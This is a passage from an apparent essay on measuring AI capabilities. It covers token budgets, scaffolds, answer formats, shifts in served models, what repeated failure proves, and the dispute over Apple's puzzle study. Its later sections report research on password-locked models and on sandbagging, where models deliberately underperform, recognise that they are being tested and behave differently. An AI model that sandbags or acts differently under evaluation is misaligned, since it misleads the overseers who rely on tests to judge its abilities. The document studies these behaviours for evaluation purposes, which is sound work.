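A bigger budget helps only if the model can keep working. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so whenever the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model (context compaction). The model could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half the runs, the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it returned only the message "Your answer has been saved". A second model ended the run if three answers in a row meant the same thing.

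The researchers then plotted performance against tokens used:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t).$$

Here $s_i$ is the best score that run $i$ reached and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. For tasks that a model either solves or doesn't, $S(t)$ is the share of runs that produced a correct answer within $t$ tokens. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget on the five main benchmarks.

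| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (jobs at a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
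| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are imprecise. McFadyen and colleagues report a FrontierMath gain of 11.7 ± 11.0 points, based on only twelve problems. The small gain on TerminalBench matters more than it looks, because it came from increasing the budget by only a little over a third.

The researchers counted a model as having levelled off if the slope of its curve at the largest budget implied that a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one point. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, all six were still improving at 10 million, and on a set of 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving.

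This difference between old and new models affects any attempt to measure progress. The newer models solved more tasks and solved them more consistently, but did not always use fewer tokens to do so. Testers who give every generation the same small budget will therefore miss part of the improvement. (How much a low score proves about a model is a separate question.)

Evaluators can also divide a large token budget among several attempts instead of using it all on one long attempt. When McFadyen and colleagues split the tokens among ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, average success rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. It rose by less than three points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath than with one long attempt. HealthBench scores therefore appear insensitive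 to budget only when the model uses all of it on a single attempt.

The scoring rule accounts for some of these gains. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers scored only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. A doctor who asks once and reads one reply would get none of the benefit of having the best of ten answers counted.

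Feedback also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers raised its score by 25 points when it was told whether it was right, and by 9 points when it wasn't. A programmer can often provide this feedback by running tests on the code, but someone who asks an expert question usually can't, because they don't know the answer.

### Scaffold

McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout, while Starace (2026) compared three in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and combine what it finds. Starace preregistered the study (he published his predictions and methods before collecting data). He ran five models on 139 questions from the two easier of GAIA's three levels, with three attempts at each question.

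One scaffold was ReAct, the standard loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. Another had the model play three roles: a planner that split up the task, an actor that carried out the parts and a rater that checked progress. The last had the model write a complete plan without tools and then carry it out in a fresh conversation.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap. On the harder questions, it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three roles. These scores leave out runs that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models, which mostly affected the two planning scaffolds. The gap is 28 points if the lost runs would have gone as well as the others, and 14 points if they would all have failed anyway.

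Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. Anthropic's three models fitted the prediction on the easier questions, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus no longer had an advantage. The prediction failed as a general rule, but the results don't establish that more capable models depend more on their scaffolds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also a flagship model, had the smallest gap on the harder questions, at 6 points.

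Starace had planned to let the models reason before answering but turned this off to control costs, so the study's results may not apply to models as people normally use them. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were also incomplete, with 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs finished.

The most serious limit is that ReAct had a web browser instead of the other scaffolds' search tool and lacked their text editor. Opus did about equally well with the two planning scaffolds, which shared the same tools, and much better with either than with ReAct. The 28-point difference could therefore come largely from the tools rather than the planning. Haiku's results are cleaner evidence that the scaffold's structure matters. With identical tools, it scored only 23% on the easier questions when it had to write a full plan first, well below its score with the three roles.

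More tool calls and longer runs did not mean better results. On the harder questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt and took the longest, while the three-role scaffold averaged 9 calls and the planning scaffold 6. It was also hard to predict which scaffold would suit which task. Starace expected planning to help with questions that had attached files, but only one of ten comparisons supported this, and that effect disappeared when he removed the runs with connection faults.

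A scaffold also controls what a model remembers. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on how many moves the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, or scaffolds. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model writes for itself. Its best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories.

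Those are the best scores at any reasoning setting. At the highest setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. With reasoning turned off, they were 35.2% and 96.7%, so Astra did far better without reasoning in one harness than with maximum reasoning in the other. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had described the likely cause two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an obvious interest in attributing a low score to the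 harness, but ARC Prize also found a large effect in its own runs with Astra on unpublished games.

Comparing scores from different harnesses made progress look larger than it was. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

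### Answer format

Testers often use multiple choice because software can score it automatically. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave models the same questions with and without the answer options. Without the options, models scored 4.8 points higher on a test of social bias, 19.6 points higher on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and 9.2 points lower on a test of general knowledge. Testers therefore can't correct for the format by adjusting every score by a fixed amount.

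Gringras does not claim that the models became less biased or sycophantic when he removed the options, because the scoring changed along with the format. Software picked out the chosen option in the multiple-choice version, while another model judged the free answers. The scoring method can greatly affect the results. When he looked for refusals by keyword instead of asking a model to judge, four of five exploratory findings appeared, reversed or became exaggerated.

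A format can also test an ability the tester didn't mean to test. Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, studied how well models track hidden information in a chess variant. Each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and capturing the royal piece wins the game. On every turn, Joshi asked the model for the probability that each enemy piece was the royal one.

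In one format, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite named the enemy pieces it most suspected of being the royal piece, gave a probability for each, and put the remaining probability under "OTHER". It gave a usable answer in 302 of 334 positions from the opening part of the games (90.4%). When it instead had to give a probability for every enemy piece still on the board, it gave a usable answer in only 82 of the same positions (24.6%). Nearly all the unusable answers left out a piece or included one that was no longer there. The model could still produce a structured reply, but it couldn't reliably list the pieces. Someone who saw only the unusable answers might have concluded that it had no coherent beliefs about the royal piece.

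Joshi then gave the model the list and asked for a row of probabilities in the same order. This made the answers easier to use, but they changed when he shuffled the list. In the three positions that allowed a proper check, reordering changed the answers 2 to 15 times as much as asking again in the same order. Attaching each probability to a named piece produced more usable answers than the original format, but shuffling still moved an average of about 18% of the probability between pieces. Joshi went back to the format with "OTHER". He tested these formats on one small model, so the figures may not apply to others, but it is useful anywhere to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of a list, and see whether the answer changes.

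### The served version

Most frontier models run on the developer's computers and people reach them over the internet, so the developer can alter the service without changing the model's name. Joshi mentions a study that followed GPT models on materials-science tasks for 18 months and found that performance varied by 9% to 43%, which the study attributed partly to unannounced updates.

If a later trial gives a different result, the model may have changed, the tester may have changed something, or both. Joshi tried to separate these possibilities with an earlier finding of his own. Flash-Lite had been badly overconfident about the royal piece. Of 62 pieces it captured or tried to capture in the confident belief that they were royal, only one was. He measured how much worse its probabilities were than an equal guess across all the pieces:

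$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\left[(p-y)^2\right] - \operatorname{mean}\left[\left(\tfrac{1}{N}-y\right)^2\right].$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives that a piece is royal, $y$ is 1 if the piece is royal and 0 if not, and $N$ is the number of enemy pieces left. Suppose the model gives 60% to an ordinary piece when 16 enemy pieces are left. Its squared error is 0.36, while giving every piece an equal probability would produce a squared error of about 0.004. A positive $\Delta$ means that the model would have done better by giving every piece the same probability.

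Joshi first repeated the study with new games and the original setup, and the finding held up at +0.053 (95% confidence interval 0.033 to 0.071). He then rebuilt the setup and ran it on the same day under the same model name, and the result fell to +0.010, with an interval that included zero. He had changed six things at once, including the reasoning setting and whether the model gave its move and its beliefs in one reply or two, so it is unclear which ones mattered. A separate, larger run with the rebuilt setup gave +0.024, which was clearly above zero, so the rebuilt setup seems to have weakened the effect without removing it.

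The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash scored −0.013 with the same rebuilt setup, better than the equal guess. It belongs to a different product tier from Flash-Lite, so the difference might not be because it is newer. The comparison was too imprecise to show whether Google had changed Flash-Lite between the first study and the repeat.

Joshi concludes that repeating a result, getting it again with a different setup, and finding that it still applies to newer models are three separate achievements. He recommends that researchers identify each finding by the model's name, when it was tested, how they asked and scored the questions, and the model's settings. In the Flash-Lite case, the claim "Gemini is overconfident about hidden pieces" would have been true or false depending on details that it leaves out.

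Old models are sometimes no longer available to test. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had already measured. Some of the others had been withdrawn from public use. The oldest, such as GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR had to test two models on the new tasks with its old software because their developer was about to retire them.

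The update changed some of the estimates considerably. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes most of the changes to the new selection of tasks and to chance. Figures for a new model and an old one are comparable only if both come from the same version of the test, and it may be impossible to retest a retired model.

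### Evidence that the setup matters less

METR also found that some changes of setup have little effect. It ran its new tasks with both its old and its new testing software. The two estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 56 and 57 minutes, and those for OpenAI's o3 were 116 and 119 minutes. On the older tasks, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software, but METR considers the overall effect small.

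Gringras provides the strongest evidence of this kind, from a preregistered study that tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds, and collected 60,112 scored answers. Two scaffolds, ReAct and a multi-agent one, each changed safety scores by less than one point on average. A third, which divided each question among several workers and combined their answers, lowered scores by 7.3 points. Much of that drop may have come from the change in format, because the scaffold usually removed the multiple-choice options before passing the question to the workers.

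He also reports that the scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Even a share as small as 0.5% can reflect a drop that matters to someone deploying the model. When each answer is either safe or unsafe, most of the variation is between individual answers, so a drop of seven points in one condition out of four would account for only about half a percent of it.

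The same scaffold can also help one model and hurt another, which an average would hide. On the sycophancy test, the scaffold that divided up the questions made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Meta's Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Gringras therefore recommends testing each combination of model and scaffold, even though the average effects he found were mostly small.

Agents' rankings may be more stable than their scores when the scaffold changes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) analysed results from 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Data from one set of scaffolds predicted agents' scores in another set poorly but predicted their order well. The predicted order is useful for choosing the better agent, although it doesn't measure how good any of them is.

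*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how far different scaffolds agree in ranking the same models, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. It finds values from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one in which agents reproduce published research. The lower value is very uncertain, with an interval from almost zero to 0.58, but the range suggests that rankings are stable across scaffolds on some benchmarks and not on others.

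It also finds that changing the scaffold often changes which tasks a model solves without changing the total. This matters little when averaging over hundreds of tasks, but people probing a new model usually try only a handful and draw conclusions from each. A model that fails one of those tasks might have solved it in another scaffold, and vice versa.

Small samples can exaggerate the effect too. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 27 points. But there were only 15 tasks, so this was a difference of four tasks, and repeating one of the trials with nothing changed gave a difference of two tasks. Before attributing a difference to the scaffold, a tester should measure how much the score varies when nothing changes.

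### The model or the system?

Critics of prompting want to measure the model itself, without the variation that prompts introduce. Holtzman and Tan hold that a model can only be tested together with a prompt. They compare this to measuring a program's speed, which depends on the computer that runs it.

Astra's 99.9% score came from the combination of the model and the harness, though TNW wrote in its headline that it came from the harness and not the model. A harness that preserves reasoning can't play a game by itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with similar harness features.

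Their analogy also allows more claims about models than they acknowledge. Programmers compare two programs by running both on the same computer. If one is faster on every computer they try, they reasonably call it the faster program. Testers can likewise run two models in several setups and credit a model with any advantage that persists across them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends this for anyone interested in the underlying model. For those interested in a finished product, it suggests treating the scaffold as part of what they are measuring.

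ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which setup should count. ARC Prize wants to compare models through one minimal interface, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through that interface alone. OpenAI wants testers to use the settings it uses in its own products. Its objection to the older setup has some merit, because it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and a harness that discards this reasoning does not suit every company's models equally well. But if each company chose its own harness, a higher score might reflect better memory management rather than a better model. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them.

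METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR staff try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix any obvious problems before they run the main test. This avoids holding a model back with an unsuitable scaffold, but some of the difference between two models may be due to how well the staff adapted the scaffold to each.

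Which approach is best depends on what the tester wants to know.

| Question | Suitable setup |
|---|---|
| Which of two models is better? | The same setup for both, repeated with several scaffolds |
| What could a skilled and well-funded user get from the model? | The best prompts, tools and scaffold anyone can find, with a large budget |
| What will customers get from a product? | The product as sold, with the requests customers actually make |
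| How fast are models improving? | The same tasks and scoring for every generation, over a wide range of budgets |

The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, because both models used the Standard harness. The 99.9% figure is better evidence of whether Astra can learn to play these games at all, because success in one favourable setup is enough under Harding and Sharadin's definition.

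Most people who probe a new model use the developer's chat application, which has its own hidden instructions, tools and limits. They are testing that product, so their results are a good guide to what its other users will see until the developer changes it. To claim that the model itself can or can't do something, they would have to test the model through another interface and with other tools, and report which ones they used.

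## When does repeated failure show that a model cannot do something?

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, only failure in every possible setup would show that a model can't do something, and nobody can test them all. People still claim that models can't do certain things, and some of them have to. For example, a developer about to release a model wants to know that it can't help an amateur build a biological weapon. The evidence for such claims is usually a number of failed runs in a few setups.

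### Causes of failure

Suppose a model fails all thirty of its attempts to break into a practice computer. It may lack the ability, but at least six other causes would produce the same result.

| Cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| No ability | The model doesn't know how such attacks work | Rule out the causes below |
| Poor prompt | The instructions don't explain what counts as success | Reword them in several ways |
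| Missing tool | The attack requires a command line and the model has none | Supply the tool |
| Too small a budget | The run ends while the model is still making progress | Raise the limit and see whether the score rises |
| Refusal | The model declines because the task looks harmful | Read the answers, or test a version without safety training |
| Broken task | The practice computer has no weakness to exploit | Have a person solve the task first |
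| Deliberate underperformance | The model could succeed but gives poor answers | Train it briefly on correct answers |

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, treat the step from a model's failure to the conclusion that it lacks an ability as an inference to the best explanation. The inference holds only if no equally good explanation allows for the model having the ability. Their example is a model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and have no direct access to the letters. They therefore compare the mistake to a problem of perception, which gives little evidence about whether the model can count.

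People also make predictable mistakes that nobody takes as proof that they lack an ability. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Early and smaller language models often gave the same answer.

An explanation that excuses a failure needs its own test, like the spelling check that McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4. If a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry", a tester could put spaces between the letters and ask again. If it still miscounts, the way the model splits text into tokens is probably not the reason.

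### What zero successes prove

Suppose that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance $p$ of success. The chance of thirty failures in a row is then $(1-p)^{30}$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095.$$

Thirty failures in thirty runs are compatible with a success rate of up to about 9.5% per run. At that rate, ten attempts would produce at least one success with probability $1-(1-0.095)^{10}$, or about 63%. When every run fails, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

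| Failures in a row | Upper bound per run | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% |

The bound is the highest success rate reasonably consistent with the results, not an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero. Ten attempts help a user only if the user can tell which one worked. This is easy when the task is to write a program that runs, but hard when it is to give advice about an unfamiliar subject.

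Runs are often less independent than the formula assumes, especially repeats of one prompt at temperature zero. If the tester instead tries thirty different tasks once each, the bound applies to the average success rate across tasks of that kind, so the model might still solve one in twelve such tasks every time it tries.

The bound also applies only to the setup that produced it. If the command line failed to start in all thirty runs, the tester has measured a model without a command line, and a thousand more runs would only make that measurement more precise. Varying the setup is usually better, but it leaves fewer runs for each version. If thirty runs are divided among six prompts, each prompt gets five, and five failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 45% on that prompt.

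### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described the underlying problem in *Changing Order* (1985), using the search for gravitational waves around 1970. The physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them, but other groups built detectors and found nothing. Their results counted against Weber only if their detectors were good enough to pick up the waves. The obvious way to prove that was to detect gravitational waves, but the dispute was about whether there were any to detect. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

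Elicitation has the same problem. Failed runs count against an ability only if the prompts, tools and training were good enough to bring it out, and the obvious proof that they were is that the ability appears. Barnett and Thiergart note that any claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability assumes, among other things, that elicitation was adequate, and they ask how anyone could assess this.

Scientists get out of the circle when they have another way to check their equipment. Collins also studied people who built a type of laser, who could tell whether theirs worked by whether it vaporised concrete. Physicists calibrated gravitational wave detectors by feeding them artificial pulses of known strength. Collins accepted that this helps but pointed out that it assumes the pulses resemble real gravitational waves. Testers of AI models can likewise choose tasks they know to be solvable, read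 transcripts to see where runs went wrong, and practise on models with a deliberately hidden ability. A dispute in 2025 showed how much the first two of these checks can change a conclusion.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a group at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many people took as proof that reasoning models don't really reason. The group tested models including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that could be made gradually larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The other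 two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

The models had to write out every move without using tools, and a simulator checked the list. The researchers analysed 25 samples from each model at each size. Accuracy on every puzzle fell to almost zero once the puzzle was large enough. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, although most had plenty of their token budget left. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt made no real difference.

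Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus took the results as further evidence that even the newest reasoning models can't reliably handle problems outside the range of their training. 25 failures are statistically consistent with a success rate of up to 11%, but the more serious objections were about the tasks.

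*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat that holds three people cannot get more than five pairs across, but Apple tested puzzles with six or more pairs and scored every answer as a failure. No model could have scored above zero on those puzzles, and more runs would not have revealed the problem. A later version of the Apple paper leaves these cases out. A later study, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), used only the Tower of Hanoi because every size of it has a solution.

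Lawsen's other main objection, that the models ran out of room to write, is weaker. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for the 4,095 moves that twelve disks require, but not for thirteen disks. Eight disks take only about 2,600 tokens. An earlier version of the reply had calculated that far fewer disks would fit, because it assumed that models list every intermediate position. After correcting this, Lawsen argued that models choose to stop early, and quoted one that did so "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early can explain an unfinished list but not an illegal move. Apple's simulator recorded where the first mistake occurred, which with eight disks was typically around move 40 of 255.

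Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks. The models were highly accurate, though there were too few trials to estimate a reliable rate. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. The objection is reasonable, but the programs do show that a user could have got the solution from the same models. Apple's test required a model both to know the procedure and to carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake, which are different abilities.

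### Later tests of the puzzles

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each size ten times. When given only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which can take up to 200 moves. It struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. It had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple used in the three-pair puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed. Claude's failure on that puzzle therefore doesn't extend to reasoning models in general.

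The Tower of Hanoi results held up better. To test whether answer length was the problem, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position the model had reached. Success still fell sharply at around eight disks. When two copies of the model worked on the puzzle together, the results got worse, with trouble from four disks upwards. The pair mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing. An attempt at elicitation can thus lower a score, and failure with an elaborate scaffold is not necessarily stronger evidence of inability than failure with a simple one.

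A model's success rate can also collapse suddenly without its reasoning having stopped. If a model gets 99% of moves right at every puzzle size, it will complete the 31 moves for five disks 73% of the time, the 127 for seven disks 28% of the time, and the 255 for eight disks 8% of the time. With ten disks, it will succeed about once in 29,000 attempts.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this explanation. The researchers kept the number of disks at ten, relabelled them at random so that a memorised solution wouldn't work, and asked for a growing number of moves. Accuracy collapsed again, following the pattern they expected from an accumulation of small random errors. They conclude that the cause was not a failure of reasoning.

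Shojaee and colleagues had answered a related suggestion by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it collapsed slightly earlier than before. This rules out unlucky token sampling as the main cause, but a program with no randomness can still make a mistake at one step in a hundred. Their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks is harder to reconcile with a fixed error rate. If it had made a mistake every 40 moves or so, as the eight-disk results suggest, it would have solved the five-disk puzzle less than half the time. The chance of a mistake at each move probably rises with the number of disks, so the accumulation of mistakes seems to be only part of the explanation.

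Two scores of zero can have different causes and need different remedies, so finding out what the mistakes were requires reading the answers. *LEAD* (2026) separates choosing a wrong move from choosing a right one and then recording the new position incorrectly. In the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini mostly chose wrong moves. In the checkers puzzle, it mostly lost track of the position, often in long rows of checkers of the same colour. The researchers suggest numbering the checkers, which would change the task's format, but they left a systematic test for later work.

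*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks, which takes more than a million moves. This shows that people can build systems with language models that go beyond the limit Apple found, but not that a model could solve the puzzle alone, because the system relied on added methods for controlling errors.

The Apple paper shows only that several reasoning models from early 2025 could not reliably write out Tower of Hanoi solutions for about eight disks or more. The output limit was not the main reason. The River Crossing results for more than five pairs are worthless as evidence about the models. The wider claim that the models lack generalizable reasoning rests on failure rates in one setup, and other explanations from the later tests fit those failures at least as well.

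### Models with a hidden ability

Apple's critics could prove that a puzzle had a solution, but not that a failing model had the ability to find it. To test elicitation, researchers need a model that they know has the ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. The examples gave good answers to prompts that contained a password and answers like those of a much weaker model to prompts that didn't. The resulting models performed well only with the password, and the researchers then tried to recover that performance without it.

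The experiments covered programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually restored performance on others, even when each had its own password.

The method worked less well when the examples were poor, and training on answers from a mediocre model often left performance far below the hidden level. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers without showing the model any. This worked for programming, but in mathematics the locked model was so rarely right that there was little to reward. These failures are worrying because testers may have no good examples to offer if a model's hidden ability exceeds their own.

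Greenblatt and colleagues accept that a planted ability may be easier to recover than one hidden for other reasons, the same reservation Collins had about artificial pulses. They had trained the models to be good at exactly these tasks and had hidden the ability behind a simple condition. In a separate experiment with very small models, recovery took two to four times as many examples when the models were locked from the start of training.

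If an ordinary model improves after fine-tuning, the training may have revealed an existing ability or taught a new one, an ambiguity that doesn't arise with planted abilities. One example can hardly teach a model to program, so a large gain after training on one suggests that the ability was already there. After thousands of examples, it is much harder to tell.

### Deliberate underperformance

The password stood in for sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) continued this work with larger models and made the task harder by including normal models. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team had to work out which ones. The second team classified one of the five models correctly by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal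 activity. It classified two correctly when it could also train the models.

Training on one correct answer to a test question restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It was a poor way to detect sandbagging, because it sometimes improved normal models too. That matters less when the goal is to find out what a model can do, which requires removing underperformance whatever its cause. Training on different tasks was ineffective, so testers need a correct answer to the same kind of question they are asking.

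Taylor and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which frontier models recognised that they were being tested, behaved differently in tests, or lowered their performance to match a weaker system. Some of this evidence comes from artificial scenarios, and the authors think basic monitoring would probably catch current models that tried to underperform. A model can also underperform without anything like a motive. For example, training meant to remove a dangerous ability may only hide it.

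The upper bound calculated from repeated failure assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations the claim is about. Sandbagging and test recognition both undermine this assumption. If a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, a thousand failed tests may give a bound that is accurate for tests but misleading for other situations.

The auditing game had only ten models and one team looking for sandbagging, which is too few to show how often testers would miss a sandbagging model. All its tasks had clear right answers, and the authors expect open-ended tasks to be harder to check. They also warn that models that sandbag for their own reasons may resist training more than models someone has locked.

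### How much elicitation is enough?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to make elicitation depend less on who does it. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises the institute's checklist for its researchers. They should establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep test answers out of any material they use to improve the model. The elicitation itself includes finding and fixing obvious failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might help. Researchers report failed attempts as well as successful ones, which prevents duplicated work and shows colleagues how much a team tried before giving up.

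Skipping this work can lead testers to greatly underestimate a model. UK AISI refers to research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. But testers can't tell from the checklist when they have exhausted the prompting techniques, and the institute treats the more intuitive parts of the craft as norms that are still developing. A completed checklist is good evidence that the testers avoided known mistakes, but it can't rule out a better technique that nobody has thought of.

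The records are also hard to read in large numbers. UK AISI's *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) mentions that the institute's tests generate thousands of transcripts. A tester who can't read them all should at least read a random sample of the failures, because the most interesting ones may be unusual.

Even perfect elicitation would not be enough to show that a model is harmless. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such claims about existing models also assume that testers have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, and that any model capable of the harm would pass their test tasks. A model can fail the test and still be dangerous if there is another route to the same harm.

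Claims about the next generation of models depend on those three assumptions and four more. The abilities that testers watch for as warning signs must be necessary for the dangerous ones and appear early enough for someone to react. Testers must also track everything that drives progress, and their forecasts must be accurate. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions, and want regulators to require developers to defend each one explicitly.

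It is better for testers to decide when they will stop before they see the results. Otherwise a developer who hopes for failure can stop early, and someone convinced that the ability exists can keep asking for more attempts. In the auditing game, the team looking for sandbagging had 160 hours for the first phase and 80 for the second, and the rules specified how confident it had to be about each model to win. The team clearly lost under those rules, though more time might have changed the result. Before testing a new model, a team could also try its methods on a locked one and choose a budget that was enough to recover a similar hidden ability.

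When testers can justify stopping depends on the kind of harm they are testing for. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart think testers may be able to stop once they have got more out of the model than malicious users could. Testers can gain an advantage by fine-tuning the model and by testing a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. For harm that a model might cause by acting on its own, there are no malicious users to outperform, so testers would have to get close to the true limit of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to show that testers have done so.

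## When does a success show that a model can do something?

A single good result may not show that a model succeeds reliably, or that it succeeded by actually attempting the task. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires both, but only in one favourable setup, which is why success looks easier to interpret than failure.

### One verified proof

In 1931 the mathematician Paul Erdős began to think about sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. If the numbers start at 1 and double each time, the largest of $n$ numbers is $2^{n-1}$. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of $2^n$.

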